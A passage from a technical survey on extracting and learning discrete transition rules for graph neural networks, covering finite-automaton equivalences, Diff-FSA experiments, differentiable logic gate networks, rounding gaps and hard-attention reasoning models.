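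The same argument works for any limit b, with stars of b and b + 1 leaves. Ahvonen and colleagues use it to show that no automaton with bounded counting can test whether a node has an even number of neighbours. A real-number network can, so by their theorem no formula of monadic second-order logic defines this property. An automaton with bounded counting cannot detect majorities either, because b red and b + 1 blue neighbours give the same counts as b + 1 red and b blue ones. For majorities, Grötschla and colleagues suggest another finite aggregation that tests whether the share of neighbours in a given state exceeds a threshold. A decision tree that splits on exact counts needs no limit b.

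If neighbour counts are capped at b and no node has more than d neighbours, setting b = d makes every count exact. Grötschla and colleagues note that bounded counting can match the Weisfeiler-Leman test on such graphs. The transition table can be large, since six states and b = 4 already require 93,750 entries. The number of states also limits what the automaton can distinguish. On an unlabelled path of 100 nodes, the test ends with 50 colours, one for each distance to the nearer end, but an automaton with four states can give the nodes at most four different labels at a time.

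It is also hard for finite automata to detect that a computation elsewhere in the graph has finished. Bonet proves this for recurrent networks that can be replaced by a cellular automaton whose states are the network's final vectors. Suppose the task is to decide whether one can keep following edges forever from a given node of a directed graph. The answer is yes for a node with an edge to itself and no for the start of a path that ends in a dead end. In Bonet's automaton, the node at distance j from the dead end settles on the jth value of a certain sequence, and the node with the loop runs through the same sequence over time. Because the network settles and has only finitely many final vectors, the sequence eventually stops changing. The start of a long enough path therefore ends with the same value as the node with the loop, so the network gives the wrong answer for one of them.

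A network can avoid this problem if it has a signal for when to stop. *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues, 2025) adds a halting function and ends the run once the function is true at every node. The paper proves that these networks can express every property in the graded μ-calculus, a logic for recursive properties, including the endless-walk example. But the construction uses counters that grow with the graph, as Bonet points out, so the set of states is no longer finite. Ahvonen and colleagues leave open whether a network could learn during training when to stop.

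### From existence to a readable rule

The equivalence theorems guarantee that a suitable automaton exists, but it may be far too large to write down. Ahvonen and colleagues observe that translating a floating-point network into a logical program increases its size only polynomially, but they measure the network's size by its full look-up table. That table has n(k + 1)ⁿ entries for n states and limit k, however few weights the network has. With a single 8-bit number per node and k = 1, it has 3 × 10⁷⁹ entries.

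Their theorem on monadic second-order logic is even less useful for extraction. The proof builds an automaton from a formula that defines the property, and someone trying to find out what a trained network computes does not have this formula.

Bonet's method starts from the weights and, for networks with maximum aggregation, gives conditions on them under which the final vectors follow a table. One set of conditions requires the weights to be small enough for differences between states to shrink at every step. Another requires the weights to be non-negative. If the weights and starting values are also whole numbers, and the network clips values to between 0 and 1, it can produce only finitely many final vectors.

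The method can produce a short rule even where the states themselves look hopeless. In one of Bonet's examples, each node of a directed graph is black or red and holds a single number, which changes as follows:

new state = clip( −½ × old state + 2 × largest neighbouring state + c )

Here c is ½ for black nodes and 1 for red ones, and a node's neighbours are the nodes its edges point to. A black node without neighbours starts at 0 and moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, approaching ⅓. The network passes through infinitely many states, but only four limits are possible. A black node converges to ⅓ if it has no neighbours, and to 7⁄9 if all its neighbours are black nodes without neighbours. A red node without neighbours converges to ⅔, and every other node converges to 1. This rule is correct for every finite graph, although it omits the intermediate states. The example meets neither set of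 conditions on the weights, so Bonet had to prove separately that the method applies.

Bonet tested the method by turning 13 logical properties into networks, extracting a table from each network and translating the table back into logic. The results agreed with the original properties in all 9,960 checks, but these networks were built from formulas rather than trained. In 2024, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau trained non-recurrent networks with maximum aggregation to predict missing facts in databases. According to Bonet, the full program equivalent to a network was typically too large to compute, and the two researchers extracted small explanations of individual predictions instead.

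## Learning a transition table by gradient descent

Translating an ordinary trained network into an automaton can produce a transition table too large to write down. Grötschla and colleagues (2024) instead fixed a small number of states in advance and trained the table itself. Their framework, GraphFSA, runs the same finite automaton on every node of a graph, and Diff-FSA is the version they trained by gradient descent.

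### A table of probabilities

Diff-FSA adapts a method developed for strings. In *Differentiable Finite State Machines*, Mordvintsev (2022) trained automata that read a string of 0s and 1s and write another of the same length. In one task, the automaton had to copy its input but replace every second 1 with a 0. The training data was a single 17-character input and its correct output.

During training, each table entry holds a score for every possible next state, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The automaton is then in several states at once, each with some probability. Let s(i) be the probability of state i, and let x(c) be 1 for the character it is reading and 0 for the other. The probability of state j after the step is

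s′(j) = sum over all c and i of x(c) · s(i) · T[c, i, j]

where T[c, i, j] is the probability of moving from i to j on reading c. This contains only sums and products, so gradients pass through it. If every probability is 0 or 1, the formula is an ordinary table look-up.

On a graph, the aggregated value of the neighbours' states replaces the character. Grötschla and colleagues store one probability for each combination of current state, aggregated value and next state. The distance automaton has four states and 16 aggregated values, so its table holds 4 × 16 × 4 = 256 probabilities, which all nodes share.

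The training data are input-output pairs. Each node starts in a state that encodes its input, so in the distance task the root starts in s1 and all other nodes in s0. Diff-FSA runs the probabilistic automaton for t steps, compares the result with the correct output states, and adjusts the probabilities by backpropagation through all t steps. After training, Diff-FSA keeps only the most probable next state in each table entry, which can add errors.

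The pairs contain no information about the steps in between. Consider a path A–B–C with A as the root, and suppose only C's label is wrong. In the correct run, A moves immediately, B waits once and then moves, and C waits twice and then moves. These six actions use five table entries, because C waits twice in the same situation. If each entry gives the right action a probability of 0.9, all six happen with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Raising any of the five probabilities makes this run more likely, so an error in C's label can also correct the entries that A and B use.

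Larger graphs need more steps, and an automaton that gives the right answer after ten steps is of little use if the answer is different after twelve. To prevent this, Grötschla and colleagues varied the number of training steps by a small random offset and added a loss that penalises any probability of leaving a final state. For the graph algorithms, they trained with about ten steps on graphs of at most ten nodes. Ten steps are just enough for the distance task, since the farthest possible node is at distance 9 and gets its label in step 10.

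### Cellular automata

The first experiments used known cellular automata. Grötschla and colleagues filled 4 × 4 grids, or paths of four cells, with random states and applied the target rule for a fixed number of steps to get the correct output. They tested the trained models on larger grids and paths for up to 100 steps. Both baselines have continuous states. One is a graph neural cellular automaton (GNCA), and the other is a recurrent graph neural network that decodes its answer from hidden vectors.

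For one-dimensional automata, the models trained on a single step had these accuracies on paths of ten cells:

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNCA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent network | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Diff-FSA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Diff-FSA also scored 1.00 throughout when its training pairs were two steps apart, even on runs of one step, which it had never seen.

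This comparison may be less favourable to discrete states than it looks. Rules for a row of cells can treat the left and right neighbours differently, but Diff-FSA is the only model for which Grötschla and colleagues mention an aggregation that separates the two. If the rule is "copy your left neighbour", a model that can't distinguish left from right must give the same output for 110 and 011, and for 100 and 001. On random states it can get at most six of the eight cases right, an accuracy of 0.75. Both baselines scored exactly 0.75 after one step, with no variation between runs. If they lacked the left-right information, we can learn little about continuous states from their failure.

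The two-dimensional tests avoid this problem because the Game of Life only requires counting. The training pairs were two steps apart, and the comparison included only models with perfect training accuracy, so it doesn't show how often training failed. Diff-FSA stayed accurate for up to 100 steps, while the recurrent network got worse on longer runs. The GNCA had learned to get from the first grid to the third without producing the correct second grid, so it went wrong at odd numbers of steps.

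Pairs of grids two steps apart don't specify the grid in between. For example, a rule that changes nothing and a rule that flips every cell give the same result after any even number of steps, so no such data could distinguish them. A finite table can have this ambiguity too, but it allows fewer intermediate possibilities. With two states, every cell must be either 0 or 1 at the middle step, and the same table must produce the right answer from there. A continuous model can have an intermediate vector that doesn't correspond to any grid.

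Wireworld, a four-state automaton that simulates electrical circuits, gave a similar result without that ambiguity. All models were trained on single steps and predicted them accurately. On longer runs, both baselines became less accurate, while Diff-FSA did not. Small errors in a continuous state carry over into the next step, whereas a transition table with every entry correct introduces no errors.

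### Synthetic automata

Known cellular automata are a small and perhaps easy sample. Grötschla and colleagues therefore built GRAB, a benchmark generator that creates an automaton with a chosen number of states and runs it on graphs of various kinds and sizes, so the correct rule is known exactly. They reported five experiments, each with a four-state target automaton and ten training runs per model. The Diff-FSA scores below are for the four-state version, and the first row is for trees.

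| Experiment | Diff-FSA, validation | Diff-FSA, 100 nodes | Recurrent network, 100 nodes | GNCA, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

On the trees, Diff-FSA kept most of its accuracy on larger graphs, while the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 1.00 on validation data to 0.81. Giving Diff-FSA five or six states instead of four made almost no difference, which is useful when the number of states in a process is unknown.

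Diff-FSA reached an accuracy of 1.00 at 100 nodes only in the fourth experiment. In the second, all ten runs fitted the validation data perfectly, but their average accuracy was 0.94 on test graphs of ten nodes and 0.91 on graphs of 100. A score of 0.94 is good for a classifier, but when the learned table is supposed to be the rule, it means the rule is wrong somewhere. A perfect fit to the validation data therefore did not guarantee that training had found the target automaton.

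The third experiment failed outright, although 0.93 looks good next to the other rows. Diff-FSA with four states had the same scores as the GNCA on the validation data and at every test size, with no variation between runs. This would happen if both gave every node the most common label. Adding states did not help. The recurrent network reached 0.98 on the validation data, so Diff-FSA missed something that could be learned.

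### Graph algorithms

Each task in the last group had a named algorithm as its target. All models were trained on graphs of at most ten nodes. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on ten-node graphs, followed by accuracy on 100-node graphs.

| Task | Diff-FSA | Recurrent network | GNCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| RootValue | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.91 | 0.50, 0.50 |
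| PathFinding | 0.85, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.89 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| PrefixSum | 0.74, 0.61 | 0.97, 0.84 | 0.49, 0.50 |

Distance is the even-or-odd task. In RootValue, one node of a path holds a 0 or a 1 that every other node has to copy. Diff-FSA performed well on both tasks, and on RootValue it generalised better than the recurrent network.

The PathFinding task is to identify which nodes of a tree lie on the path between two marked nodes. Diff-FSA scores higher on larger trees. The path tends to take up a smaller share of a larger tree, which makes "not on the path" the right answer for more of the nodes, so the higher scores are probably not a sign of good generalisation. The GNCA's score rose similarly, from 0.58 to 0.89. Diff-FSA scored 0.85 at 20 nodes, and by 100 nodes its lead over the weak baseline had shrunk to 0.02.

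An automaton with three states (marked, remaining and dropped out) and a counting limit of b = 2 can solve this task. An unmarked node drops out once at most one of its neighbours remains, and the nodes left at the end form the path. So if the limit used in training was at least 2, training failed to find a solution that the automaton could express.

PrefixSum is harder. Each node of a path holds a bit, and its output should be the sum of all bits to its right, modulo 2. Diff-FSA reached only 0.74 on graphs of the training size and fell to 0.61 at 100 nodes, where guessing gives 0.50. The recurrent network did much better at every size, so the inputs contained enough information.

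Part of the difficulty may be memory. A node's left neighbour must read both the node's answer and the node's bit. GraphFSA uses one final state per class, so a node that has finished shows its answer but no longer its bit. A correct automaton therefore needs extra states that hold both until the neighbour has read them. Distance doesn't need such states, because each label follows directly from the one before it.

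The ten PrefixSum runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.20 at 100 nodes. Two perfect runs and eight at the level of guessing would give almost exactly this average and standard deviation, but Grötschla and colleagues don't report the runs individually. If the runs did split this way, it would be worth training many times and keeping the best table, but more runs would not help if all of them were mediocre.

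A failed run still produces a table of the same size and form as a successful one. A person could follow every line of the table from a failed PrefixSum run and predict its output on any path, even though the table doesn't compute prefix sums. Someone reading the table would notice the failure only if they also checked each entry against the task.

### Entries that training never uses

Some entries can't be checked against the task this way because the situations they describe never arise. In the Game of Life experiment, the counting limit was b = 5, which allows 6 × 6 = 36 aggregated values for two states. On a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined, every cell has exactly eight neighbours. If k of them are alive, 8 − k are dead, so only nine of the 36 values can occur, one for each k from 0 to 8. This leaves 54 of the 72 table entries without training data.

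These entries cause no errors on a torus. But on a grid with edges, corner cells have three neighbours and other edge cells have five, and 17 of the 36 values can occur. For example, a dead corner cell with three living neighbours should come alive. This neighbourhood, three living and none dead, cannot occur on a torus, so a table trained there has an arbitrary entry for it. A table that is perfect on one kind of grid can therefore fail on the other, and Grötschla and colleagues generated both kinds.

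In the distance automaton, the unused entries result from the automaton's own behaviour. On a connected graph with one root and at least two nodes, the root starts next to nodes in s0 and nothing else, so only one of the 16 entries for s1 ever applies. A node waiting in s0 can meet seven situations:

- before the first step, its neighbours are all in s0, all in s1, or in both;
- later, they are all in s0, or some are in f0 or in f1 (never both), with or without others still in s0.

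The case with all neighbours in s0 appears in both lines, which is why there are seven and not eight. The table as a whole then divides as follows:

| Entries | Number | What determines them |
|---|---|---|
| Current state f0 or f1 | 32 | the loss for leaving a final state |
| Current state s0 or s1, situation occurs | 8 | the training labels |
| Current state s0 or s1, situation never occurs | 24 | starting values and traces of early training |

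Early in training, the probabilities are still spread over many states, so a little probability can pass through situations that never occur in the finished automaton. This changes the table entries for those situations, and nothing corrects them afterwards. The summary of the distance automaton, in which a waiting node takes the opposite of its neighbour's label, is therefore reliable only for the entries that occur. The other 24 entries can have any value in a trained table that scores 1.00.

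One of these is the case of a waiting node that sees both f0 and f1. Adding a second root does not produce it if both roots start at the same time, because each node follows the nearest root. It can arise if the second root starts one step late or if nodes update at different times. If the two roots are neighbours, even their first move is undetermined, because each begins next to a node in s1, which never happens in training with a single root.

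Grötschla and colleagues drew their trained distance automaton twice. The complete diagram has 32 transitions, one from s0 and one from s1 for each of the 16 aggregated values. By the count above, only eight of them can occur in the task, but the diagram doesn't distinguish these from the other 24. The partial diagram keeps only the transitions from observed runs, which makes the rule easy to see. It is the better diagram for understanding how the automaton solves the task, while the complete one is more relevant to someone who plans to run it on a new kind of graph, ideally with a note of how often training used each entry. Observing runs can never show that an entry is unreachable, and Kuusisto and Reiter's result implies that no algorithm can settle this for every automaton.

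Mordvintsev draws only the transitions that the automaton used on its training string and treats all others as undefined. In one of his tasks, the training input contains only 0s, so the entries for reading a 1 have a gradient of exactly zero and keep their starting values. If those values are small random numbers, rounding picks a next state at random. Mordvintsev also tried starting values that favour staying in the current state. Rounding then produces the rule that reading a 1 leaves the state unchanged, which looks learned but comes entirely from the initialisation.

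An entry can also be wrong even if training used it. In another task, the automaton had to replace every fourth 1 with a 0. In 1,000 training attempts, Mordvintsev obtained a four-state automaton 217 times. These included seven different automata, all correct on the training string. The intended counter appeared only 84 times, and the second most common automaton appeared 83 times. The training error could not rule out the wrong automata, but more varied strings would have.

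Small training graphs also leave gaps in the table. With four states and b = 3, one aggregated value means that a node has at least three neighbours in every state. This requires at least 12 neighbours, so the value can't occur in a graph of ten nodes but can in a graph of 100. Such gaps may partly explain why Diff-FSA fitted the validation data in the second GRAB experiment but made errors on larger graphs, though Grötschla and colleagues did not trace those errors to particular entries.

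### Successors

Several newer methods choose the training data so that no entry is missing. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained a model on all 512 possible neighbourhoods of the Game of Life, each a 3 × 3 grid of living and dead cells. The model got all of them right, so it had learned the whole rule. It is a circuit of logic gates instead of a table. During training, each gate has a probability distribution over the 16 logical operations on two inputs, and afterwards it keeps the most probable one. Of the 3,199 gates, 336 did more than pass on an input.

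A circuit also handles unseen cases differently from a table, because it applies the same gates to them as to the seen ones, while each table entry is independent of the rest. Miotti and colleagues trained another circuit to produce a checkerboard from random starting grids, with eight bits per cell and a loss only after the last of 20 steps. A table over a cell and its eight neighbours would have 2⁷² entries, nearly all of them unused in training. The learned circuit reduced to five gates, which determine the result in all of those cases. It still produced the checkerboard on a larger grid when it ran for four times as many steps.

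These experiments were on regular grids. Wu, Zhai and Zhang (2025), in *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation*, applied learned gates to road networks, where junctions have different numbers of neighbours. Each node's initial state is its number of neighbours, and the gates choose among operations such as addition, subtraction, maximum and minimum. The choice of operations is discrete and readable, but the states are real numbers, so there is no finite transition table to extract.

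In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) work with general graphs and use each local instruction of an algorithm as a training example, instead of training on the algorithm's inputs and outputs. They prove that the resulting network executes the whole algorithm without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if each node has bounded memory and a bounded number of neighbours. The proof covers breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, among others, but assumes an average over many infinitely wide networks. The learning experiments cover only message flooding, in which nodes pass on a message until all have it. On all trees with seven nodes, accuracy rose to 100% as the number of averaged networks grew.

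The network also turns every output into 0s and 1s before passing it on. When Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues removed this step, accuracy fell as the graphs got larger, which agrees with the Wireworld result. But whoever writes the instructions must already know the algorithm. The instructions therefore solve the problem of missing entries for someone who wants a network to execute a known rule, but don't help someone who has only observed the behaviour. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2025) also obtained perfect test scores with discrete states and trained on the algorithm's own state transitions.

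A missing label is a smaller problem than an input that never occurs. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes experiments on one-dimensional cellular automata in which training hides the correct output for some neighbourhoods at every step. Those neighbourhoods still occur, and a wrong prediction for one of them causes errors in visible cells from the second step on. The model can therefore learn the hidden outputs indirectly, much as an error in C's label can correct the entries for A and B. A wrong value in one of the 54 unused entries of the Game of Life on a torus causes no such later error.

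The strongest results so far are on grids of symbols, not graphs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained automata that move over such a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. The training data record what the expert automaton read, wrote and did next at every step, but not its internal states. Diff-FSA is trained on less information, since its pairs contain only the start and end of a run. After training on 25 recorded additions of binary numbers with at most three digits, the model added numbers of 5,000 digits, the largest size tested.

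One version of the model has a softmax table like Diff-FSA's. Keeping the most probable option in each entry gave automata for binary arithmetic and for simulating any Turing machine. Papazov and colleagues proved that these automata carry out the target algorithms exactly for inputs of any length, which was possible because the table is finite. Diff-FSA's accuracy scores don't establish whether its automata are also exact for every input.

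Some entries go unused here too. Papazov and colleagues note that a task's valid inputs may never take the automaton through all its transitions. Building on an earlier theorem, they add that no method can learn every such automaton from recordings whose number and length grow only polynomially. This matters little for a task like addition, because the proof has to cover only the inputs that are sums.

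## Rounding relaxed rules to discrete ones

Diff-FSA trains a table of probabilities. Rounding it gives the table that a person reads, which has a single next state in each entry. Unless every learned probability is 0 or 1, the two tables define different functions. Gradient descent reduces the relaxed model's errors, and the rounded rule may make more or fewer errors than that model. The rounding gap is the relaxed model's accuracy minus the rounded rule's, so it is negative when rounding improves accuracy.

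### Two worked examples

Suppose a node in state A moves to B with probability 0.4, to C with 0.3 and to D with 0.3. B leads to class 0, while C and D lead to class 1. The relaxed model gives class 1 a weight of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so it predicts class 1. Rounding keeps only the move to B, so the discrete rule predicts class 0.

If class 1 is always correct here, more training fixes the mismatch. Gradient descent lowers B's score and raises those of C and D, which overtake B after six steps with a cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 0.1. But the mismatch can be permanent. Suppose the table can't distinguish two kinds of node, and 60% of the nodes that use this entry belong to class 1 and 40% to class 0. A weight of 0.6 on class 1 then minimises the loss, so the gradient is zero and training stops there. The relaxed model is right for 60% of these nodes and the rounded rule for 40%. Kim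 (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, calls this hedging, where a mixture can have a low loss even though no single option in it does.

In the second example, rounding helps. A node has reached its final state and should stay there, but the table gives staying a probability of only 0.99. If no weight ever returns, the final state keeps about 90% of its weight after ten steps (0.99¹⁰) and about 37% after 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). If all the lost weight goes to one wrong label, the relaxed model gives the wrong answer from step 69 on. The rounded rule keeps the node in its final state forever. A model trained on runs of ten steps could easily have this flaw, because it adds little to the loss on runs that short.

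### Relaxed logic gates

Rounding a circuit of logic gates raises the same problem as rounding a table. Miotti and colleagues built their cellular automata with a method that Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues developed for very fast image classifiers in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). The wiring between gates is fixed, and training only chooses which logical operation each gate performs. Before rounding, each gate outputs the average of the results of all 16 logical operations, weighted by their softmax probabilities.

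The inputs have to be relaxed too, because a weighted average is usually neither 0 nor 1. Each operation therefore becomes a formula that accepts any numbers from 0 to 1:

| Gate | Relaxed formula | Result for 0.6 and 0.6 | Result for 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 0.36 | 1 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 0.84 | 1 |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab | 0.48 | 0 |

When both inputs are 0.6, the relaxed AND gives 0.36, which rounds to 0. If we round the inputs to 1 first, AND gives 1. The relaxed and discrete functions can therefore differ even at a gate that has fully converged to one operation. Kim splits the rounding gap into a selection gap, from replacing the mixture of gates with one gate, and a computation gap, from replacing that gate's formula with its truth table. The computation gap disappears if the inputs are binary, because the formulas then match the truth tables.

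For the Game of Life, Miotti and colleagues could rule out a rounding gap because the rounded circuit was correct on all 512 possible neighbourhoods. On a larger grid, it produced the game's gliders and stable blocks.

The trained circuit is much harder to read than the rule it computes. A person can trace any one input through the 336 gates that do more than pass on a value, but would be unlikely to recognise the Game of Life in them. A circuit designed by hand needs only 26 gates. Seventeen of them add up the eight neighbours, giving one bit worth 1 and four bits worth 2. The other nine compute whether the cell lives, which it does if exactly one of the four bits worth 2 is on and either the bit worth 1 is on or the cell is already alive. The loss measured only errors, so training did not favour this arrangement.

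Some of the 336 gates may also have no effect on the output. In the checkerboard circuit, 22 gates did more than pass on a value, and removing those without a connection to the output left the five gates mentioned earlier, a circuit small enough for a person to read. The circuits for less regular images were much larger, with 577 gates for the outline of a lizard and 465 for a grid of coloured stripes. Miotti and colleagues also report numerical instabilities in training that required extensive tuning.

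The rounded checkerboard circuit tolerated non-simultaneous updates, which the distance automaton does not. It had been trained with simultaneous updates, but it still produced the pattern when a random 60% of the cells updated in each step.

Wu and colleagues adapted the method to road networks. They wanted an update rule that makes similar road networks easy to group together, so they had no target algorithm to recover. After every pass through the training data, they rounded the gates and tested the rounded model on validation data. They stopped training only when the rounded model did well, regardless of how well the relaxed model did.

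On 50 cities, the learned rules had an average silhouette score of 0.93, where 1 means perfectly separated groups, compared with 0.46 for the best earlier method. But a simpler rule, which subtracts the neighbours' average from a node's state, scored 0.90. Wu and colleagues offer it as the more interpretable version because they found it hard to explain why the learned rules work, even though every operation in them is visible.

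### Measured losses

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Removing the Discretization Gap in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, found that rounding lowered accuracy by about 3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Deeper networks had larger gaps during training. In a 12-layer network, 49.81% of the gates were about as undecided after training as before it. Gaps were small on simpler images, such as handwritten digits. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, trace rounding errors and weak gradients to using 16 separate scores per gate. Their alternative needs a quarter of the parameters and 8.5 times fewer training steps.

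*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that rounding can fail even when every gate is close to a discrete choice. Suppose 1,000 gates each output a constant, 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01, and the network's output is their sum. If the correct output is 10, the relaxed network is exactly right, since 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, but rounding sets every gate to 0, so the sum is 0. Setting any ten gates to 1 would give a perfect discrete circuit, but choosing the most probable option for each gate separately can't find it. The same failure occurs with more gates and even smaller probabilities of a 1, so no level of confidence below certainty guarantees that rounding is safe. Small leaks add up across gates here, much as they did over time in the second worked example.

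Gerlach also rounded single gates in trained image classifiers and measured how the loss changed. In the last convolutional layer, a gate's indecision had almost no correlation with this change (0.05 and 0.02 in the two architectures).

Errors matter more if a circuit feeds its output back into itself, as every automaton does. Bührer, Plesner and colleagues trained such a circuit to translate English into German (*Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, 2025). Rounding reduced its accuracy from 30.9% to 27.7%, even though the training loss included a term that pushed the word representations towards 0 and 1.

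In *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026), Damera, Matheu and colleagues found that rounding each gate separately was inadequate for recurrent circuits, because one wrong gate affects every later step. Their circuits use three truth values (true, false and unknown) and monitor whether an agent in a maze meets a specification. After rounding, they go through the gates one at a time and replace each with the candidate that agrees best with the relaxed network's outputs on recorded runs. They repeat this until nothing improves, which usually takes three to seven passes.

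Even so, accuracy on one specification fell from 77.9% to 55.4%. On another, it rose from 69.4% to 70.4%, so the rounded model slightly outperformed the relaxed one. The repair takes computing time, and it also makes the circuit partly a surrogate, fitted to the network's behaviour on particular runs. The circuit may therefore match the network less well on other runs.

### Reducing the gap during training

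The simplest remedy is to lower the softmax temperature. Dividing all scores by a temperature τ before applying softmax makes the probabilities more extreme if τ is below 1. For the first worked example, this gives:

| Temperature τ | Probability of B | Weight of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

At τ = 0.1, the relaxed model agrees with the rounded rule only because it now also answers 0. Lowering the temperature after training would therefore make the two agree without correcting the rule. If the temperature falls during training, the loss rises when the answer changes, and gradient descent can still move weight from B to C and D. People therefore usually start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, which is called annealing.

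The drawback is weaker gradients. The gradient for an option's score is proportional to the option's probability times the difference between its output and the mixture's. Once one option has a probability near one, its output is almost the same as the mixture's, and the other options have probabilities near zero. All the gradients are then tiny, so an early mistake can become permanent.

Gumbel-softmax sampling adds random noise to the scores before softmax. The noise for each option is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Each option then has the highest noisy score with probability equal to its softmax probability. In the first example, B would have the highest noisy score in 40% of the draws and C or D in 60%. Training therefore continues to sample the alternatives, but the gradients are noisier, and a softmax over the noisy scores is still a mixture.

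Straight-through gradients remove the mixture from the forward pass. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) describes this procedure for both gates and their connections. The network computes its output with argmax, but backpropagation uses the gradients of softmax, as if the network had computed the mixture. In the first example, the model now outputs 0 during training too. If class 1 is correct, the loss is high immediately, and the softmax gradients raise the scores of C and D. There is no selection gap, but the gradients come from a different function than the one that produced the loss, so they can point in the wrong direction. A small change in the scores can also switch a gate abruptly.

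Yousefi and colleagues combined Gumbel noise with straight-through gradients, which reduced the rounding gap by 98% and left no gates undecided. Their network reached the ordinary network's best rounded accuracy 4.5 times faster, although each training step took about 5% longer. They attribute the improvement largely to the noise, which favours solutions that are stable under small changes in the scores.

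Kim tested the two ingredients separately on black-and-white images of handwritten digits and reached a different conclusion. The gaps below are in percentage points at τ = 2, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy after rounding at any of five temperatures:

| Training method | Largest gap during training | Final gap | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax mixture | 24 | 0.6 | 97.2% |
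| Mixture with Gumbel noise | 40 | 2.1 | 85.6% |
| Straight-through | 0 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Straight-through with Gumbel noise | 1.1 | 0.0 | 51.0% |

Adding noise to the mixture made the gap larger, while a discrete forward pass nearly or completely removed it with or without noise. In Yousefi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, straight-through gradients also reduced the gap more than noise alone did, but slightly slowed training. Both sets of results support the discrete forward pass, but the benefit of noise is less certain.

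The 51.0% comes from a temperature of 0.05, at which the gradient concentrates on whichever gate the noise selected. Kim found a similar collapse on CIFAR-10, to 18.9%. Yousefi and colleagues still reached 54.7% on CIFAR-10 at τ = 0.01, against 57.8% at τ = 1, but needed 972,000 training steps to come within 1% of that result. Kim trained for 60,000 steps, so part of the collapse may be due to very slow learning.

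In straight-through training, the temperature no longer affects the forward pass, so one can choose it solely for its effect on the gradients. Kim's method CAGE keeps the temperature high while the choice of gates is uncertain and lowers it as the choice becomes clearer. CAGE raised the lowest accuracy of the noisy straight-through method on the digits from 51.0% to 98.2%. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) had already proposed a low temperature for the forward pass and a high one for the backward pass.

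Another option is to switch to discrete gates partway through training. Gerlach did this for all gates at once after 400,000 of 600,000 steps, and the final circuit scored 66.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.6% for rounding only at the end. Schedules that fixed gates one by one were not consistently better. CAGE has no selection gap during training, but this doesn't guarantee the best discrete rule. In the same test it scored 63.3%, less than ordinary training with rounding at the end, although it was slightly ahead on a larger network.

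### Which function to evaluate

Researchers who present a discrete rule as their result should report the accuracy of the rounded rule, because the relaxed model is a different function from the one readers will use. They should also compare training runs by the accuracy of their rounded rules, since the run with the best relaxed model may not have the best rounded rule. Proofs should also be about the rounded rule, as Papazov and colleagues' proofs about rounded automata are.

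The rounding gap is useful for diagnosing failures, but it is a poor measure of quality. In the low-temperature example, the gap is zero although both functions are wrong. In Kim's runs that collapsed, the gaps were −40 and −59 points because the random choices during training did more damage than rounding.

A rule meant to explain the relaxed model also needs a fidelity score. In the second worked example, the rounded rule is right at step 100 and the relaxed model is wrong, but a test that stopped after ten steps would show perfect agreement. Both scores should therefore come from runs as long and graphs as large as the ones people will use the rule on.

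## Discrete states and hard attention inside a larger network

A transition table over neighbour counts cannot represent edge weights or node numbers, because these can take any value. Many graph algorithms need them: Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm compares sums of edge weights, and breadth-first search needs node numbers to choose between two equally close parents. In Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning (DNAR), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore kept a neural network as the update function and restricted what passes from one step to the next. They first posted the design in February 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

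DNAR belongs to neural algorithmic reasoning, a field in which researchers train networks to imitate known algorithms step by step. The training data usually include hints, which are labels for the algorithm's intermediate states. For breadth-first search, a hint can be the set of nodes reached so far.

### How the network is constrained

DNAR starts from an ordinary attention network. Each node scores its neighbours, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the node receives the weighted average of the neighbours' messages. This average changes with the size of the graph. Suppose the neighbour that matters has a score of 5 and all others have 0. Its weight is 0.94 among ten neighbours but only 0.13 among 1,000, where the other messages make up most of the average. DNAR uses hard attention instead, so each node receives only the message from its highest-scoring neighbour.

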